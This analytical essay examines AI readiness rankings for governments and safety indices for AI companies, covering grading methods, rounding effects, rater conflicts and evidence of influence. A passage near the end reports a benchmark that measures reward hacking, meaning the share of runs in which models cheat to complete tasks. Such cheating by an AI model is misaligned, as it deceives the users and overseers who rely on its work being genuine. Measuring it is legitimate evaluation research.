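### Boasts, targets and changes of policy

Governments notice the Oxford Insights ranking. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated 40th place, which the correction later changed to 41st, and cited "99.63%" as a record level of digitalisation. That figure looks like a score on one part of the index, not the share of services available online. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry called a rise from 145th to 118th "remarkable progress", according to AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*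 (2026). Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* linked Kazakhstan's rise of 16 places to stronger policies and digital infrastructure.

Statements like these are weak evidence of social pressure, because they take little effort to make and ministries rarely issue press releases when their country falls in the rankings. The statements do suggest that officials expect an audience at home or abroad to care about the rank.

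Setting a target is a stronger reaction, because the government can then publicly fail to meet it. The clearest case is Uzbekistan, whose president approved an AI strategy in October 2024 with several goals for 2030, including a place in the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index. *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (President of Uzbekistan, 2024) also provided an interest-free loan of $50 million, set up an AI centre and made the digital minister personally accountable for the results.

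Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy aims for the top 15 countries in AI, according to Levy Yeyati. The Star's *Vietnam looks to become AI hub in Asean by 2030* (2021) reported that Vietnam's 2021 strategy aimed for the top 50 worldwide and the top four in Southeast Asia. Having such a strategy can itself help to raise a country's rank.

Uzbekistan rose 17 places in the 2024 edition and another eight in 2025, to 62nd. Its president attributed the first rise to the strategy and the new centre. But both dated from October 2024, so they had little time to achieve anything before that year's ranking. If they helped, it was probably because having a strategy earned points.

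More substantial changes followed. By August 2026 Uzbekistan's government had put $24 million worth of computing infrastructure into operation, including a new supercomputer, and had appointed 222 AI advisers to regional and local governors. *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026) lists these measures alongside the goal of reaching the top 50. But the same strategy also aims for $1.5 billion in AI products and services, so the government would want computing power even if nobody ranked the country.

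Levy Yeyati goes further, arguing that governments "invest for the index", for instance by opening showcase institutions. His evidence is thin. He says that the United Arab Emirates recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings, and a footnote cites what he describes as anecdotal evidence that Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility. A later, peer-reviewed version from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), says only that flaws in the indices "might incentivize" such behaviour.

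No study has identified a causal effect of an AI index on a government's policy. Such a study would be difficult with the Oxford Insights data because the index, like Doing Business, covers nearly every country. National AI strategies have also been spreading for other reasons, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) finds the fastest growth among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. GIRAI leaves out about 60 of the countries that Oxford Insights covers, so a researcher could compare ranked and unranked countries over several editions if policy in the two groups was following similar trends before the ranking began.

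So far there are only hints that GIRAI puts pressure on governments. In Nigeria, Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* reported the country's 38th place alongside calls for an AI law based on constitutional rights. This is the domestic pressure that Kelley and Simmons describe. But the group had already been making the same demand, and it is not yet clear whether the ranking makes that demand harder for the government to refuse.

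### Raters that advise the governments they rate

Uzbekistan's case also raises a question about the rater, because Oxford Insights works with a government it ranks. In *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026), Uzbek government officials connected the country's rise with this cooperation, which began in 2024. It had produced strategic documents on AI in the public sector, ethical frameworks and new approaches to procurement and regulation. The two sides were also considering a local presence for Oxford Insights.

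In Beaumont and Towns's terms, Oxford Insights is both a referee and a coach. It helps governments write the kinds of document that score well in its own index, and a better rank makes its advice look effective. Uzbekistan scores much higher for policy capacity and governance (about 80 on each) than for infrastructure (47). That fits the concern but does not prove favouritism, because many countries are better at writing policies than at building data centres, and good advice could legitimately raise a score.

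Oxford Insights is open about its work for governments, and its chief executive writes in the 2025 report that it has been a "privilege" to support many of them with AI. Anyone can download the full dataset and check the firm's arithmetic, but they would need the underlying evidence and scoring notes to tell whether its analysts scored a client's strategy more generously than another country's. The firm can expect questions about such favoritism, because World Bank managers pressed staff to alter China's data, and Oxford Insights has far fewer layers of oversight than the Bank.

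The Global Center also has ties to governments and companies. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists policy advice among the Center's main activities and describes contributions to AI strategies, as well as projects with Google and Meta. GIRAI's main funders are public bodies in Canada and the United Kingdom, two of the countries it ranks. The Center describes itself as independent, and it recruited its researchers through an open competition. A different person gathers the evidence in each country, which makes it harder for a funder or client to influence the results, but the Center still decides how to turn that evidence into a score.

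## Indices that grade AI companies on safety

Kelley and Simmons's theory is about governments, and their definition of a global performance indicator excludes ratings of companies. The AI Safety Index otherwise looks much like one, since it is public, compares companies and is meant to change their behavior. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published four editions since late 2024. Whether the theory extends to the index depends on who would hold a bad grade against an AI company.

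### Audiences for a company's grade

For an AI company, the nearest equivalents to voters and opposition parties are customers, staff, investors and legislators. Customers can switch suppliers more easily than citizens can change governments, but a business choosing an AI model may care more about price and quality than about the developer's whistleblowing policy.

Staff more closely resemble the officials whose professional pride matters in the original theory. Skilled AI researchers can work elsewhere, and some share the institute's worries. In October 2025 an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. By the following summer, 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it, a tiny share of the companies' workforces.

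A poor safety grade could make investors either less or more interested in a company. The professionals who marked down a low-ranked country in Doshi and colleagues' experiment had reason to see the rank as bad for business. Investors might similarly take a poor safety grade as a sign of future lawsuits, but they might also take it as a sign that the company releases products faster than its rivals.

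Legislators can pass laws that bind a company, which no outside audience can do to a sovereign government. They may be the audience the institute most wants to reach. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the low grades of December 2025 on a lack of regulation. If the index works by persuading legislators, companies would be responding more to the threat of a law than to embarrassment, and low grades for the whole industry would help the institute's case for regulation.

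A safety ranking also has to overcome commercial competition, whereas Doing Business could draw on governments' wish to attract firms. A government that simplifies its business rules loses nothing if its neighbour does not, but an AI company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that releases one.

### How the institute grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators in six domains. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France.

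| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, military use | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Danger thresholds and who enforces them | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans to control AI that exceeds human ability | D+ | 6 |
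| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of the rules a model should follow | B+ | 0 |

The institute's staff gather evidence, mostly from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also send each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026. Seven outside reviewers then grade the companies in the domains they know best. The reviewers are told what each letter grade requires but are given no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer may base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers.

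The institute converts the letters into numbers on the scale American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Each domain counts equally, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry the same weight as the ten on information sharing.

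### The difference between a C and a C+

Based on the published scores and letters, the institute appears to round down, giving a company a letter only when its score reaches that letter's value. The table compares the published grades with the grades companies would get if their scores were rounded to the nearest letter. The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

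| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Published 2026 grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
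| Mistral | Not covered | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03 points, leaving it 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score dropped by more than twice as much, but its grade stayed at a C. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B-. The Future of Life Institute also reports OpenAI's grade inconsistently, as a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text above it.

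OpenAI's score could have fallen without any change in its conduct, since a few small changes of opinion could produce a drop of that size. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and one lowers a single grade from B to B-. The domain average falls by 0.075, and the overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.0125. Three such changes among the 24 grades would lower a company's score by more than OpenAI's fell. Between the two editions, two reviewers also left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

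Rounding down also affects the headlines. The institute stressed that one company each from the United States, China and Europe had failed, but only Mistral would have failed if scores had been rounded to the nearest letter. Larger differences are more informative, such as Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta. xAI's drop of more than half a point in about seven months is also too large to be explained by a few reviewers changing their minds.

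### Have companies reacted?

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta raised its score. Reviewers may have become stricter, so the lower scores do not prove that companies became less safe. But the institute opposed the most important policy change in this period.

AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause at such a threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding promises about its own conduct with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, also stop under terms everyone can verify.

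A pause is probably the hardest promise to keep in a safety framework, so this is a demanding test for any index. It is also unclear how much the index penalised the retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers thought the framework was more detailed than its rivals' and credited its provisions for outside review. A company that cared only about its grade would have learned that it could abandon a central promise and still get a higher grade.

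Practices that an index praised have not always continued either. In an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute commended Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk. These trials test whether access to an AI system makes people better at dangerous tasks. In summer 2026 the institute found no company running such trials on the flagship model it assessed.

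The best evidence of influence concerns whistleblowing, the subject of 16 of the survey's questions. OpenAI was once the only company with a published whistleblowing policy. By December 2025 Anthropic had given the institute details of its policy and promised to publish it, which it did by the next edition. The promise and the timing suggest that the index may have helped. But a company might also publish such a policy because its staff or lawyers want one. The other seven companies still had not published one.

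Meta's reaction is easier to connect to the index. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and it did. xAI answered the previous survey but not the 2026 one. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and took the participation of more than half the companies as a sign that they care. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the share that answered had fallen from five in eight to five in nine.

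Grades have improved over a longer period. The first edition, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ and Meta an F, according to United Nations University. Some of the improvement may be real, but the institute has since changed its panel and its set of companies, so the grades, like Egypt's readiness scores, are not comparable across editions. A better test would use companies' different entry dates to check whether each began to disclose more after its first grade. With nine companies, that test could detect only a large effect.

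The record of an older index suggests that such influence may not last. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Average scores rose from the first edition in 2023 to the second in 2024, then fell in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, participation also fell, with 74 percent of the companies CRFM contacted agreeing to submit a transparency report in 2024 and only 30 percent in 2025.

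The fall looks smaller among the nine companies that Stanford scored in both years. All nine prepared their own reports in 2024, and seven did in 2025, when Stanford's team prepared the first drafts for Anthropic and Mistral. But this comparison leaves out any company that took part in 2024 and was not scored again. In Kelley and Simmons's theory, regular publication maintains pressure, but here companies found they could stop cooperating. Anthropic did so while keeping the best grade in the other index.

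### Disputes over the grades

The institute relies heavily on what companies choose to reveal. It cannot verify their claims and assumes that official reports are true. It does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish the details. A careful company that reveals little could therefore receive a worse grade than a careless one that communicates well.

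Disclosure is arguably part of safety, because outsiders cannot rely on precautions they know nothing about. That is a fair reason to reward disclosure, but the grade then measures demonstrated safety more than actual safety. The reviewers also use evidence that companies would prefer to keep quiet. For example, they criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic, even though its written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable.

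Companies are harder to grade when there is little information about them. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Chinese companies also make fewer voluntary commitments, partly because they are subject to binding rules and official standards. The institute gives reviewers a summary of those rules and lets them decide how much credit a company should get for complying.

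Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint has some basis, since the institute advised Meta in 2025 to be more cautious about releasing weights. But open weights do not explain all of Mistral's grades. Mistral promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but had not done so two years later.

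Other doubts concern the rater's impartiality. Tegmark says that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", and several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants companies to show that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million. No company comes near that standard. People who worry about a danger often study it, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Still, a panel with a wider range of views might grade existential safety less harshly, and any low grades it gave would be more persuasive to companies that dismiss the present panel.

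The institute also organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The 37 indicators include endorsing that statement and answering the institute's survey. A company can thus earn credit for supporting the institute's campaign and cooperating with the institute, neither of which makes a model safer.

The effect appears to be small. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, raising one from an F to an A would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That is more than the 0.03 that made the difference for OpenAI, but reviewers don't have to weight the indicators equally. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both companies received a D for information sharing. The institute could remove the two indicators without losing much, and critics would have one less easy target.

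An index is harder to game when reviewers choose their own weights than when it uses a fixed formula. A government can work out how many points a new strategy will add to its score in the Oxford Insights index, but an AI company cannot be sure how much a new policy will raise its grade. However, the Future of Life Institute also publishes advice on how each company can raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of its suggestions, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, do take only modest effort, but its suggestion that Anthropic restore its pledge to pause would take more.

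The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven experts agreed that OpenAI deserved about 2.28 or whether some gave it a B and others a D. Publishing the range of grades in each domain, without names, would let readers judge which differences between companies are meaningful.

### Grading the company or testing the model

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, measures them against thresholds, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. This narrower scope makes a rating easier to interpret, but a good framework may describe precautions that a company never takes. SaferAI's ratings are not a fully independent check on the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its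 evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers do the scoring.

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks of how models behave, including how well they resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. One benchmark measures "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which each model cheats. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also makes the items hard for outsiders to check.

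OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The two Google models differ by 54.8 percentage points, more than seven times the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's best model.

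A customer could not learn how both models behave from a single grade for Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Index's current harms domain covers only one flagship model per company, which for Google was then Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index and the cheating test partly agree. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in the cheating test, and a model from xAI, which failed in the index, cheated in 50.9 percent of runs.

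Gray Swan's results also reach a different audience. A business can use them to choose between two models from the same supplier, and a developer gets a new result when it releases a new model, without waiting for the next edition of an index. That could put more commercial pressure on companies than a C+ does, though the tracker is too new for anyone to know. It would also encourage them to fix whatever Gray Swan tests.

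Even if a model passes every test, the results reveal little about whether its maker would delay a dangerous successor, listen to a worried employee or tell the authorities about an accident. A company-level grade makes most sense as a judgement of how well prepared the company appears to be for such decisions. Employees and legislators have more use for that judgement than customers do, and the reviewers' written reasons and the domain grades are more useful to them than an overall letter grade that can change with a few hundredths of a point.
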